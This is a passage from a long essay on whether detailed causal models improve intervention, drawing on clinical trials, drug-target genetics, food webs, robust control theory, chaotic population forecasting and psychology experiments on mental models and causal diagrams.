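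Williamson illustrates the thesis with mobile phones. The largest study the International Agency for Research on Cancer considered found more of certain cancers among the heaviest users, and another large study had a similar result. Because evidence for any mechanism was weak, the agency thought chance or bias was a more likely explanation and did not conclude that phones cause cancer. Williamson also discusses a 2001 trial in which someone prayed in 2000 for half of a group of hospital patients who had been ill between 1990 and 1996. The trial reported that the patients prayed for had had shorter fevers. Williamson thinks doctors can reject this result because no known mechanism could produce it.

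Howick replies that they could reject it on ordinary statistical grounds. The prayers made no clear difference to deaths, the other effects were tiny, and a researcher who measures enough outcomes will find some difference by chance. He also thinks waiting for a mechanism can be dangerous. In the nineteenth century Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic procedures reduced deadly fevers after childbirth, but doctors rejected the finding, arguably because there was not yet a germ theory to explain it. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain.

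Williamson replies that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Enough good trials showing a large effect can provide that evidence by ruling out the other explanations. This answers the aspirin objection, but it also makes the thesis much weaker support for detailed understanding, since lithium meets this requirement even though nobody can say how it works.

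Evidence about mechanisms can make a trial unnecessary. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to put enough oxygen into their blood, but a machine can add the oxygen outside the body. Early studies suggested that this raised survival from about 20 to about 80 per cent, and doctors understood well how it worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, in which babies who did not get the treatment died. Williamson considers the trials unnecessary. His argument depends on both the mechanism and the size of the benefit, since a difference of 60 percentage points is hard to attribute to bias. It therefore does not extend to encainide and flecainide, which had no such record of saving lives.

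### Comparing one mechanism with another

The philosopher Daniel Steel has proposed a way to use mechanisms to apply a study's result to a different population. Applying the result requires knowing that the two populations are alike in the ways that matter, but anyone who already knew how the cause worked in the new population would not need the study. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. His solution, comparative process tracing, is to learn the mechanism in a population where experiments are possible, then check the new population only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. Stages near the outcome are especially useful to check, because an earlier difference matters only if it changes what happens later.

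Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, which affects rats and mice very differently. Rats, mice and people all first convert it into the same substance. Mice then neutralise that substance very effectively, but rats and people do not. Researchers could therefore learn, without having to cause cancer in people, that the rat is the better guide to whether aflatoxin causes cancer in humans.

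Howick and colleagues raise four problems with using mechanisms in this way. Knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete or wrong, as with the heart drugs. Laboratory findings about mechanisms may also not carry over to patients. In the laboratory, for instance, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids, yet a clinical study found no fall in the steroids it measured. Mechanisms can behave paradoxically too, as when drugs for epilepsy cause seizures. Finally, they think Steel doesn't escape the circle, because his comparison used evidence from human cells, and if researchers can learn the relevant facts from people, they no longer need the rats.

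Tonelli and Williamson (2020), in *Mechanisms in clinical practice*, reply to each. They treat paradoxical reactions as further cases of incomplete knowledge and point out that doctors rarely rely on a single laboratory study. Their answer about the circle is more persuasive. Finding the same stages in people shows that a poison could cause cancer in them, but not that it does on balance, because another process might cancel the effect. The animal experiment provides evidence about the overall result.

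Cancer agencies do reason like this, with mixed success. Williamson reports that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had no usable human studies of benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical found in smoke, but classified it as a cause of human cancer because it causes cancer in animals through mechanisms that people share. The agency did not draw the same conclusion about d-limonene, which causes cancer in male rats through a protein that only they have. In 2000 it lowered its estimate of the danger from DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics, because the known mechanism in rats and mice did not seem relevant to people. By 2011 researchers had found other ways DEHP could cause cancer, some of which did seem relevant, and the agency raised its estimate again. What it knew in 2000 may have been true, but was not enough to justify lowering the estimate.

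### When mechanistic reasoning is good enough

Howick would accept mechanistic reasoning as evidence on two conditions. Researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to an outcome patients care about, and established how those mechanisms behave when someone intervenes. They must also take into account that the mechanisms are complex and probabilistic.

Howick's example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and a person with a wider airway can breathe more easily. Researchers ran a trial of radiotherapy and found that it improved breathing. Howick questions whether the trial was ethical, since the answer was already clear. But it was clear partly because earlier clinical studies had shown that the treatment shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Mechanistic reasoning was needed only for the short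 step from a smaller swelling to easier breathing.

Knowing a mechanism also gives doctors good reason for caution. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors could have suspected that the usual dose would be dangerous for them. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those with a burst one. A brain scan shows which kind a patient has had, so doctors can give aspirin only to those it is likely to help.

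One recent success required detailed knowledge, but only of a small part of a disease. People with cystic fibrosis have a faulty version of a protein that carries chloride through cell membranes. More than 2,000 mutations can cause the disease, and in most patients little or none of the protein reaches the cell surface. In a few patients, the protein reaches the surface but does not work well enough. Chemists designed ivacaftor to activate the protein in patients with one such mutation, who make up less than 5 per cent of the total. It improved their lungs in trials. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for other mutations of the same kind without a randomised trial of each. Tonelli and Williamson note that nobody fully understands how the faulty protein leads to lung disease. The chemists did not need to know this, because they could target the protein directly and use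 a trial to measure the drug's effect on patients.

### Natural experiments with genes

The best statistical evidence that causal knowledge helps intervention comes from drug development, where only about a tenth of the programmes that start testing in people end in approval. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that programmes are 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence supports them.

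A drug programme has genetic support when people with a variant of the gene for the drug's target, usually a protein, have a different risk of the disease or of something closely related. For example, people with certain rare mutations in the gene PCSK9 have very little LDL, the harmful part of total cholesterol, and much less coronary heart disease. Companies therefore developed drugs that block the protein this gene encodes, and doctors now prescribe them.

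People inherit their variants largely by chance, before they have any disease, so comparing people with different variants is something like running a randomised trial. Researchers can learn that changing the protein changes the risk without learning the steps in between. Genetic support is thus structural knowledge, which shows that a target matters and sometimes whether to raise or lower its activity. Doctors had no comparable evidence about extra heartbeats, which they knew only to be associated with sudden death.

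Minikel and colleagues took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of programmes added since 2000. They compared these with 81,939 links between genes and traits. A pair counted as supported if its gene had a link to a trait whose medical label was at least 0.8 similar to the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each stage of testing they calculated

relative success = (Xₛ / Nₛ) / (Xᵤ / Nᵤ)

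where N is the number of pairs that entered the stage, X is the number that moved on to the next, and s and u stand for supported and unsupported. Multiplying the ratios for all the stages from the first human trials to launch gave 2.6. The advantage was 3.7 for genes known to cause inherited diseases, and it grew with researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene. The size of a variant's effect made no detectable difference, probably because a drug can change a protein much more than a common variant does.

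The figure describes programmes that had already reached human trials, not the chance that a newly discovered gene will lead to a drug. Minikel and colleagues illustrate the difference with type 2 diabetes, where marketed drugs targeted 4 of 19 genes that cause inherited forms of the disease, but only 2 of 645 genes newly linked to it by recent large surveys. Most of the genetic support also emerged after companies had chosen their targets, so the study did not test what happens when a company uses genetics to choose.

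In 2026 a genetics researcher went through the data in *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* and found many errors. The database counted the target of statins as three successes because it listed nearly the same condition under three names. It gave one target an approval for stroke that the critic had never heard of. The similarity scores matched melanoma with a tumour of the adrenal gland, but did not match heart attack with acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. The critic also objected to treating all genetic support as a yes or no, when some of it is far stronger than the rest. The analysis also ignored the direction of effect, so a programme counted as supported even if the drug blocked a protein that the genetics implied it should activate.

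A reader replied that several of the problems the critic identified, including missing directions and uncertainty about which gene is responsible, would make the advantage look smaller than it is. For example, drugs counted as genetically supported that push in the wrong direction should fail and lower that group's success rate. This is a fair answer to random mistakes and missing directions, but not to duplicates, because counting a supported success three times can raise the estimate and makes it look more certain than it is. Companies may also have spent more on programmes with genetic support, which would help those programmes advance even if their targets were no better. The advantage is probably real, since it was larger where the genetic evidence was better, but its size is uncertain.

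Even if the advantage of genetic support is as large as it appears, trials are still needed. If 9 in 100 programmes without genetic evidence for their targets reach the market, then about 23 in 100 with such evidence do, and the other 77 fail.

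## Whether a more accurate model gives better control of a system with feedback

A drug aimed at the right protein can still fail because changing one part of the body affects the outcome by several routes. When two routes push in opposite directions, the result depends on how strong each one is, and a small error in estimating either strength can lead to the opposite recommendation.

Suppose the fishermen in a bay want more cod and propose to cull seals. Seals eat cod, and each extra unit of seals directly lowers the cod by a = 0.5 units. But seals also eat a larger fish that hunts cod. Each extra unit of seals lowers that predator by b = 0.8 units, and each unit of the predator lowers the cod by c = 0.7. The net effect of one more unit of seals on the cod is

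bc − a = 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.06

So the seals are good for the cod, and a cull would be a mistake. But if b is really 0.7, the net effect is 0.49 − 0.5 = −0.01, and a cull would help.

The mistake would do little harm here, because −0.01 is almost no effect. It would do more harm if b were really 0.3, since each unit of seals would then remove 0.29 units of cod. Large errors can also be harmless. If a were only 0.1, a biologist could estimate b at half its true value and still correctly advise against the cull. The accuracy people need depends on how nearly the two routes cancel, which they can learn only by measuring both.

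### Predicting a food web

A real bay has dozens of species, and effects also return to where they started, as when more cod feed more seals. Ecologists put all the direct effects in a table A, where each entry is the effect of a small increase in one species on the growth of another. If people apply a steady push I, such as a yearly cull, the populations shift by an amount ΔB until the push and the reactions balance:

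AΔB + I = 0, so ΔB = −A⁻¹I

The inverse, A⁻¹, adds up the effects along every route from one species to another, including routes that loop. An error about how two species of plankton interact can therefore affect the advice about seals.

In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis took the feeding links from published food webs and assigned them random but plausible strengths. He repeated this many times, and the resulting predictions often disagreed even on whether a species would increase or decrease. *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs* (Iles and Novak, 2016) reports that in this and later studies, the share of correctly predicted directions fell towards 50 per cent, the share expected from a coin toss, as the strengths became more uncertain.

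Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) studied real and simulated webs in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*. They found that predictions required very accurate measurements of interaction strengths once a web had about 25 interactions between pairs of species, which can happen with as few as eight species. Poor estimates of those strengths still gave better predictions on average than knowing only which species helped or harmed which. More exact knowledge helped, but ecologists would need a great deal of it to be confident about a large web.

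Indirect effects can outweigh the direct one. *Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs* (Montoya, Woodward and colleagues, 2009) analysed nine unusually well-measured webs, from a Scottish estuary, an English stream and seven soils. For the stream, researchers had dissected the guts of more than 4,000 predators to find out what they ate. In 40 per cent of the predator–prey pairs, the predator's net effect was to increase its prey, as in the seal example. These effects were calculated from the measured links, and nobody removed the predators to check. The calculations also assume a small disturbance, which a large cull would not be.

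Iles and Novak found some reason for optimism, because food webs with more links among the same number of species were more predictable in their simulations. Earlier studies had mostly drawn interaction strengths from fixed distributions, but in nature these strengths depend partly on body size, since small animals use energy faster for their weight than large ones. Iles and Novak simulated 5,000 webs that followed this rule, introduced errors of up to a factor of ten into the strengths, and counted how many predictions still had the right direction.

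This happens because well-connected webs have many very weak links and a few strong ones. An indirect effect is roughly the product of the links it passes through, so a chain of three links, each with a strength of 0.1, contributes only 0.001. The few strong, direct links determine most outcomes. Accurately measuring only the strongest 5 per cent of links improved predictions considerably in these webs, whereas in earlier work by Novak and colleagues, measuring even the strongest half had not helped much.

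In large webs with few links, which may be the usual kind in nature, the predictions were still only slightly better than a coin toss. Iles and Novak also warn against simplifying a web by merging species or dropping weak links, because that changes the pattern that makes it predictable. Ecologists may need to include the weak links in the model but may not need to measure them well. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (2013) offers a procedure for choosing what to measure next, and finds that precise mortality figures are among the most valuable measurements.

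### The best controller for a slightly wrong model

An ecologist can blame poor data for a bad prediction, but an engineer usually knows the equations of a machine and most of the numbers in them. For such machines, control theorists had worked out how to calculate the best possible controller. Their method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, assumes linear equations, a quadratic measure of performance and Gaussian noise. In an LQG controller, a filter runs a model of the machine alongside the real one to estimate the variables that no sensor measures. A control rule then multiplies these estimates by fixed numbers, called gains, to set the machine's inputs.

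If sensors measure every variable, the controller needs no filter, and theorists had proved that the optimal rule then keeps the system stable when the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out the commands) has any strength above half of what was expected. They did not know whether a controller with a filter had a similar guarantee until John Doyle's two-page note, *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978), showed that it does not.

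Doyle's counterexample has two variables, both of which grow by themselves unless something holds them back:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, u is the controller's command, and m is the strength of the actuator, which the designer believes to be 1. A sensor measures x₁ with some noise, and nothing measures x₂. The designer wants to minimize the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q gives errors more weight than effort.

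In the best controller, the control rule has a gain of f = 2 + √(4 + q) on both estimates. The filter corrects both estimates with a gain of d = 2 + √(4 + σ) whenever the sensor disagrees with the model. Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10. The first condition then requires m to be below 1.01, and the second requires m to be above 0.92. (A full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93.) If the actuator is more than 1 per cent stronger than the designer believed, x₁ and x₂ grow without bound. With q = σ = 10,000, this happens if the actuator is more than about 0.01 per cent stronger. Engineers had often adjusted designs in this direction because they believed it made the designs less sensitive to error.

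The controller is so fragile because it relies on the model for x₂. The filter estimates x₂ partly from what it assumes the actuator has done, and if the actuator does slightly more, the high gains turn a small error into a large correction. With sensors on both variables, the same control rule would work for any m above 0.2. So would a much cruder one that uses no filter:

u = −10(x₁ + dx₁/dt)

This rule reacts very strongly to sensor noise, so it performs worse than the optimal controller when the model is exactly right. But the optimal controller fails if the model is wrong by more than 1 per cent.

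Doyle chose the example to settle whether LQG controllers are guaranteed to tolerate errors in the model, and many of them tolerate much larger errors than the one in his example does. He concluded that designers must test the margins of each design. As a partial remedy, he suggested designing the filter as if the system had more noise than it really has. In 1979 he and Gunter Stein showed that fictitious noise in the right place can recover much of the lost tolerance in many systems. The designer deliberately gives the filter a less accurate description of the noise so that it relies less on the rest of the model.

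### Designing for a range of models

Control theorists developed this idea into a field called robust control, in which engineers design for every model within a stated distance of their best one. For a system with one command and one measurement, a standard test is

W(ω) × T(ω) < 1 at every frequency ω

W is the largest fractional error the designer thinks the model could have at that frequency, and T is how much the controlled system amplifies sensor noise. In Doyle's example with gains of 10, T reaches 100 for very slow changes, so the model must be accurate to within 1 per cent. A designer who thinks the actuator could be 20 per cent off has to choose a controller that keeps T below 5, and accept somewhat worse performance if the actuator matches the model exactly.

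A more accurate model still helps, because a smaller W lets the designer use a more aggressive controller. But the designer also has to know how wrong the model might be, and adding detail to the model does not provide this information. A designer who assumes an error of at most 5 per cent has no guarantee that the controller will work if the actual error is 10 per cent.

Engineers can't design a controller that resists every disturbance either. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode proved that, in most practical feedback systems, reducing the effect of disturbances at some frequencies increases it at others. In 1999 Jean Carlson and Doyle proposed a similar trade-off for complex systems in general, which they called highly optimized tolerance. A system designed for the disturbances its designers expect can handle those very well but be very vulnerable to others.

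Carlson and Doyle illustrated this with a forest fire model. A simple version is a strip of 100 plots, each holding one tree except for four that the owner leaves bare as firebreaks. Lightning has only ever struck the first 20 plots, so the owner leaves plots 5, 10, 15 and 20 bare, and no fire there can burn more than four trees. But a spark from a new power line at plot 60 burns all 80 trees beyond the last firebreak. If the owner had spaced the firebreaks evenly, at plots 20, 40, 60 and 80, every fire would burn 19 or 20 trees.

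The clustered layout is also fragile to planting mistakes. If a worker plants a tree in plot 20, lightning at plot 17 burns 85 trees. The owner's knowledge of past lightning was perfectly accurate. A less confident owner would have lost more trees in ordinary years and fewer in the worst one.

The model shows that an efficient design of this kind can be fragile, but it doesn't show that every efficient design must be. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that giving extra weight to very large losses when designing such a forest makes disastrous fires much rarer. To do this, the owner only has to accept that fires might start somewhere new, and doesn't need to predict the power line.

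### What two theorems about models prove

People who think control requires a detailed model sometimes cite the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. By a good regulator they meant one that makes the outcome Z as predictable as possible, measured by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

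If a heater comes on at random on half of all cold days, the house is warm on half of those days and cold on the other half, so the entropy of the house's temperature on cold days is 1 bit. If the heater comes on every cold day, the house is warm on all of them and the entropy is 0.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. They called this matching of responses to states a "model". One response can match many states, so a thermostat qualifies even if it only distinguishes temperatures below 20 degrees, when it switches the heating on, from all others. The theorem does not require the regulator to represent the boiler, the walls or the weather. It also does not require a good outcome, because the best regulators are defined as those that minimize the entropy of the outcome, and the temperature of a house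 that is always at 5 degrees has zero entropy.

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle (1976) for linear systems. If a controller brings the error back to zero even when the system's parameters change slightly, it must respond to the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance or the moving target. It does not need to contain a copy of the system it controls.

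Suppose a car is on cruise control and reaches a hill that would slow it by 10 kilometres an hour without correction. A controller that adds power in proportion to the error, with an overall strength of 9, leaves the car 10/(1 + 9) = 1 kilometre an hour too slow. A second controller keeps adding power as long as there is any error, so it can settle only when the error is exactly zero. This also works on a steeper hill or with a worn engine, even though the controller has no information about either.

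The second controller's only internal model is a running total of past errors. When the error is zero, the total stays constant, like the slope of a steady hill. To cancel a repeating disturbance, such as waves that rock a ship every ten seconds, a controller needs a built-in ten-second oscillation. If the period is slightly wrong, some of the rocking remains. The designer therefore has to know the waves accurately but the ship only roughly.

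Feedback of this kind also requires knowing which direction an action works in. If pressing the accelerator slowed the car, the second controller would press it harder and harder. Similarly, if the manager of the cod fishery believes that a cull helps when the seals are actually protecting the cod, every bad year will lead to a larger cull and fewer cod. Feedback can make up for not knowing how strong an effect is, but not for having its sign wrong, and ecologists find the sign hard to predict in a large food web. They could test it by changing seal numbers in a few bays, but the answer might take years. Researchers have recently tried feedback controllers on the internal activity of language models, which responds to changes almost at once.

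### When the right equations gave the wrong forecast

The models discussed so far have been slightly wrong. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) tested whether a model with exactly the right equations would give the best forecasts. They generated populations from known equations, added noise, and used standard statistical methods to estimate the equations' parameters from the data. The estimates were often far from the true values, and the forecasts were poor.

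A method with no equations for the population gave the most accurate short-term forecasts. It searches the record for times when the population behaved as it does now, and predicts that it will change as it did then. It needed the record of only one variable, even when several were interacting.

The simplest of the four models in the study shows what went wrong. If N is the population as a share of the maximum the habitat allows, then apart from noise the next generation is

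Nₜ₊₁ = rNₜ(1 − Nₜ)

With r = 3.7 the population is chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly. Two populations that start at 0.400 and 0.401 are at about 0.73 and 0.49 after fourteen generations. Even a forecaster with the right equation and the right r will soon lose track of the population if the starting count is slightly wrong.

Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, explain why this misleads the statistical method. Suppose the population varies around its average with standard deviation s. Always predicting the average gives a typical error of s. Running the true model for a long time gives a path that varies as much as the real one but is no longer related to it, so the typical error is √2 × s, or about 41 per cent more. Over a long record, a wrong value of r that produces a steady population therefore seems to fit better than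 the true value, so the method chooses the wrong value and treats the real swings as counting errors.

Hartig and Dormann cut the 50 generations of data into ten pieces of five, too short for the paths to drift apart, and fit all the pieces with a fresh starting point for each. On 50 simulated records with r = 3.7, the estimates of r were nearly unbiased, and the forecasts for the following generations were only slightly worse than those from the true numbers. Short-term forecast errors were also lower than those Perretti and colleagues had reported for the model-free methods.

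This is good evidence that the fault was in the fitting, not in the equations, but weaker evidence that mechanistic models generally outperform model-free methods. Hartig and Dormann tested only the simplest of the four models and compared its errors with published figures instead of running the model-free methods themselves. They also gave the fitting program the true size of the random variation in population growth and, as the original study had done, started each forecast from the true population, although an ecologist counting fish would know neither value.

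Perretti and colleagues replied that nobody has the correct equations for a real population, and called the belief that somebody does "the true model myth". *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* nevertheless defends models with explicit equations, because standard checks can reveal when such a model is likely to fail. If a model passes these checks, forecasters can use it to simulate data and estimate how uncertain their forecasts are.

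Comparisons of epidemic models have not found one that is best overall either. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared how well 14 models, some mechanistic and some purely statistical, predicted the number of people in hospital one and two weeks ahead in simulated outbreaks. Each model was the best at some point and the worst at another.

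### Forecasting is not intervening

The model-free method relies on the future resembling some part of the past, so its forecasts, like those from the Phillips curve, can fail once somebody changes the system. *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* gives the example of a formula fitted to infections during a lockdown, which we should not expect to predict infections after the lockdown ends. A mechanistic model can represent the change in contacts between people, but it has many parameters that are hard to estimate from the data.

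A fair test would therefore compare two models on interventions absent from their training data. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* proposes such a test for models that predict how cells respond to new drugs or genetic changes. Researchers would build one model with known biochemical rules and a black-box model of the same size, then train both on the same data with the same tuning and computing budget. They could then attribute any advantage in predicting the effects of new interventions to the rules.

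The chaotic population shows that forecasting and intervening can require different degrees of accuracy. Suppose a manager tries to stop the swings by removing a quarter of each new generation, which multiplies r by 0.75. In this equation, a population settles down when r is between 1 and 3. Harvesting lowers r from 3.7 to 2.775, so the population should level off at 1 − 1/2.775, or about 0.64. The model-free method could not have predicted this from a record without harvesting. The prediction is close to what Hayek called a pattern prediction, since the manager knows that the swings will die away but not what the population will be next year.

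If the manager had used the faulty statistical method and estimated r as 3.4, forecasts of the unharvested population would be useless after a few generations. But the advice about harvesting would be almost the same, because 3.4 × 0.75 is 2.55, and the manager would expect the population to level off at 0.61 instead of 0.64. The error would matter only to a manager who tried to harvest as little as possible. With r estimated as 3.4, removing 15 per cent would appear to be enough to make the population level off, but the true r after harvesting would be about 3.15, and the population would keep alternating between a high level and a low one.

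## Whether people act better when told how a system works

The fishery manager had a slightly wrong model but did the arithmetic correctly. People often make mistakes even with an accurate account of a system. They may misread it, forget it, or fail to see what it implies for the choice in front of them. Psychologists have studied this by teaching some people how a system works and comparing what they do with what untaught people do.

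### A control panel from Star Trek

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to work a small control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights. The goal was always to make one of the lights flash. Twenty people first studied what was supposedly behind the panel, an energy weapon on the starship in the television series *Star Trek*. In this account, power flowed from the ship through a booster into two stores, and the knob and buttons determined which store discharged into the weapon. The other twenty learned nothing about the inside. Everyone then memorised the same ten procedures, two for a working machine and eight for machines with broken parts.

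People who knew the layout took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, and the others took 270. In three later tests they used a correct procedure 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and they worked faster. Kieras and Bovair put the typical improvement at about 20 per cent. The gap was wider for skipping the pointless steps in some procedures, such as pressing a firing button when the booster's light was off and no power could be reaching either store. A week later, people who knew the layout skipped these steps in 48 per cent of the cases where they could, and the others did so in 16 per cent.

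The lesson also had drawbacks. It took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 over the ten procedures, so by the end of training it had taken more time than it saved. People who knew the layout also gave up too early more often. About 50 times they wrongly decided that the weapon could not fire and never pressed the button, while the others did this about 15 times. They also missed some of what the layout implied. If the main store's light is on but the weapon does not fire, the weapon itself must be broken, so the other store can't help. About 80 per cent of the people who knew the layout tried the other store anyway, as did 90 per cent of those who had never seen it.

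Kieras and Bovair then had ten more people work out the procedures for themselves. The five who knew the layout fired the weapon with almost no wasted moves. Four of the other five needed 26 moves on average to find a procedure that takes 5. In the first round of faults, the group without the layout used about 23 moves per fault, against 9 for the group with it, and some of them suspected the experimenters of changing the rules. But the machine responded at once to everything they did, and by the last round the group without the layout needed about 8 moves, the same as the others.

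Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, looked for the part of the lesson that had helped. Some of his 30 participants learned how the controls, lights and internal parts were connected. Others read a text of similar length that left out the controls and described the weapon's imaginary physics, including dilithium crystals and "energon rings". Participants who had learned the connections needed an average of 6.3 moves, compared with 21.0 for those who had not. Neither the physics nor the *Star Trek* story made a significant difference.

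Kieras and Bovair argued that an account of a device is useful if people can infer from it what to do, and that such an account can be "very superficial and incomplete". Nearly everyone can make a telephone call without knowing how the exchange works. The experiments support this view for operating a machine, but no participant had to repair one. A technician who had to rebuild one of the energy stores might well need to know the physics.

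### Steering a system that moves by itself

A control panel does nothing until someone touches it, whereas an economy or a patient changes anyway. Goode and Beckmann (2010), in *You need to know*, gave 75 people a simulated system with this property. They could set three inputs, A, B and C, on each turn, and had to bring three outputs, X, Y and Z, to target values. The letters stood for nothing in particular, so nobody could fall back on what they already knew. The next values of the outputs were

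X′ = X + 0.8A + 0.8B

Y′ = 0.8Y + 1.6A

Z′ = 1.2Z − C

Suppose all three outputs are at 10, and the goal is to raise Y to 16 and leave the others where they are. Y would fall to 8 by itself, so A has to be 5. That also raises X by 4, so B has to be −5 to cancel it. Z grows by a fifth each turn, so C has to be 2. A person who doesn't know that A also affects X will move X off its target when correcting Y.

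Goode and Beckmann explained all of these links to some participants, some of them to others, and none to the rest. Participants who got the full explanation controlled the system best, and those who got none did no better than a simulation that chose its inputs at random. The second result may not generalize. *Structural Knowledge, Control Performance and Reasoning Ability in Complex Problem Solving Tasks* (2008) describes a similar comparison of 60 students, in which control again improved with knowledge but even the uninstructed group did better than chance.

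Students who had already explored a system also improved more when they were told how it worked. In *With a little help …*, Goode and Beckmann (2017) let students experiment with the same system for 14 turns. Of the 89 who completed the study, three worked out the whole structure. Everyone then tried to reach a set of targets. Half of them next watched a narrated video that explained the links, then tried again with a correct diagram on the screen. Their average distance from the best possible settings, on a scale from 0 to 34, fell from 13.9 to 10.2. The others tried again with only their own diagrams, most of them faulty, and improved from 13.9 to 13.2.

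Several earlier researchers had found no such benefit. In a study by Süß, people managed a simulated shirt business with 24 variables and 38 links between them. Those who had studied a diagram of the links knew more about the business than those who had explored it, but they ran it no better. Preußler found that people benefited from a diagram only after they had practised with it until they could reach their targets. Goode and Beckmann suspect that participants in the earlier studies could not relate the diagram to the controls, or had forgotten the explanation by the time they needed it.

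Complexity may matter as much as presentation. In another study by Goode, people could no longer use the information once they had to consider three links together to reach one goal. In the 2017 study, students who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning gained more from the video. Food webs and economies have far more than three links, and even a correct, well-presented account seems to help only people who can keep the relevant links in mind together.

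### Control without an explanation

People can also learn to control a system that they cannot explain. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people manage a simulated sugar factory by deciding how many workers to employ. Its output followed a simple rule that they never saw:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output + a small random amount

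Here workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. A manager who wants 9,000 tons might reasonably employ 900 workers and keep the number there. If the previous output was 6,000 tons, the next will be about 12,000, the one after that about 6,000, and so on, so the factory can look erratic even though the manager's policy hasn't changed.

With practice, people got better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control of the factory only if they also talked through their decisions as they made them.

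Practised managers may have learned a set of responses, such as using 700 to 800 workers after an output of 6,000, rather than the rule. A questionnaire about how the factory works in general could miss this knowledge. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses how hard it is to establish whether such knowledge is explicit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can control a system without a general account of how it works, but weaker evidence that they can't put any of their knowledge into words.

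The factory was also easy to learn through practice. It had one input and one output, and managers saw the result of every decision immediately. Goode and Beckmann's students had three inputs, three outputs and only seven turns to reach their targets, which may be why practice alone helped them so little.

### When true information made choices worse

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked participants about body weight, a subject on which most people already have opinions, unlike phasers or a system made of letters. Participants read about Jane, a new student who wants to avoid gaining weight without giving up her friends or her homework. They chose the best single option for her from a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding her friends and watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was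 the most direct cause of weight change.

Of the 1,718 people analysed, a third saw only the question, and 88.8 per cent of them chose the diet, which was the correct answer. Another third also read a short text about what affects weight, and 82.7 per cent of them chose the diet. The rest saw the same information as a diagram, and 80.1 per cent of them chose the diet. Most of the additional wrong answers were for the weekend walk. The diagram marked each cause with a plus or a minus sign, so it showed the direction of an effect but not its size. People who took it seriously could easily have concluded that any exercise would be enough.

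A diagram had the opposite effect in a question about Bob, who has type 2 diabetes and is meeting friends at a fast food restaurant. Among people without diabetes, 70 per cent chose the best advice without a diagram and 87 per cent with one. Zheng and colleagues concluded that causal information helps people who are new to a subject and hinders those with experience of it. *Having too much information can lead us to make worse decisions* (Reynolds, 2020), an article for the British Psychological Society, reports that accuracy among people with diabetes "dropped to just 50%". Five of the ten who saw the diagram were right, compared with eight of the thirteen who did not see it, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

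The main results held up when Zheng and colleagues repeated both questions with new participants. On Jane's weight, the diagram lowered accuracy from 89 to 77 per cent, and on Bob's diabetes, it raised accuracy among people without the disease from 67 to 87 per cent. But the questions differed in more than familiarity, because Bob's diagram came much closer to giving the answer than Jane's did. It concerned diet and exercise, and the best option, a salad and a bike ride, was the only one to combine them.

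Two members of the team, Samantha Kleinberg and Jessecae Marsh, found in 2023 that causal information can help people even with a familiar subject, if it is limited to the causes relevant to the question. They gave people a large diagram of everything that affects body weight, a short one with only the relevant causes, or no diagram. People with the short diagram chose the intended answer 84 per cent of the time, and the other two groups 68 per cent. Across twelve more topics, including buying a house and giving to charity, the figures were 73 per cent with short diagrams, 60 with large ones and 59 with none.

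When Kleinberg and Marsh added two irrelevant factors to each short diagram, accuracy fell from 75 to 63 per cent, which was not reliably better than having no diagram. But when they coloured the relevant part of a large diagram orange, without removing anything, accuracy rose from 65 to 81 per cent. People could evidently use a large diagram if they were shown which part mattered. The harm from two extra factors may also be less consistent than it first appeared. In a later experiment, 800 people chose how much information to see, and those who asked for "a little extra" did nearly as well as those who asked for the basics.

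A person must already know which answer to steer people towards before they can draw a diagram that contains only what matters, or colour in the right part. One of Kleinberg and Marsh's questions was about Daniel, who is overweight and likes to watch television and cook. A short diagram linking food advertisements to diet and diet to weight changed people's advice without giving them a better reason for it. Far fewer recommended adding vegetables to his cooking, and many more said he should fast-forward through the advertisements. Kleinberg and Marsh do not think either answer is clearly right.

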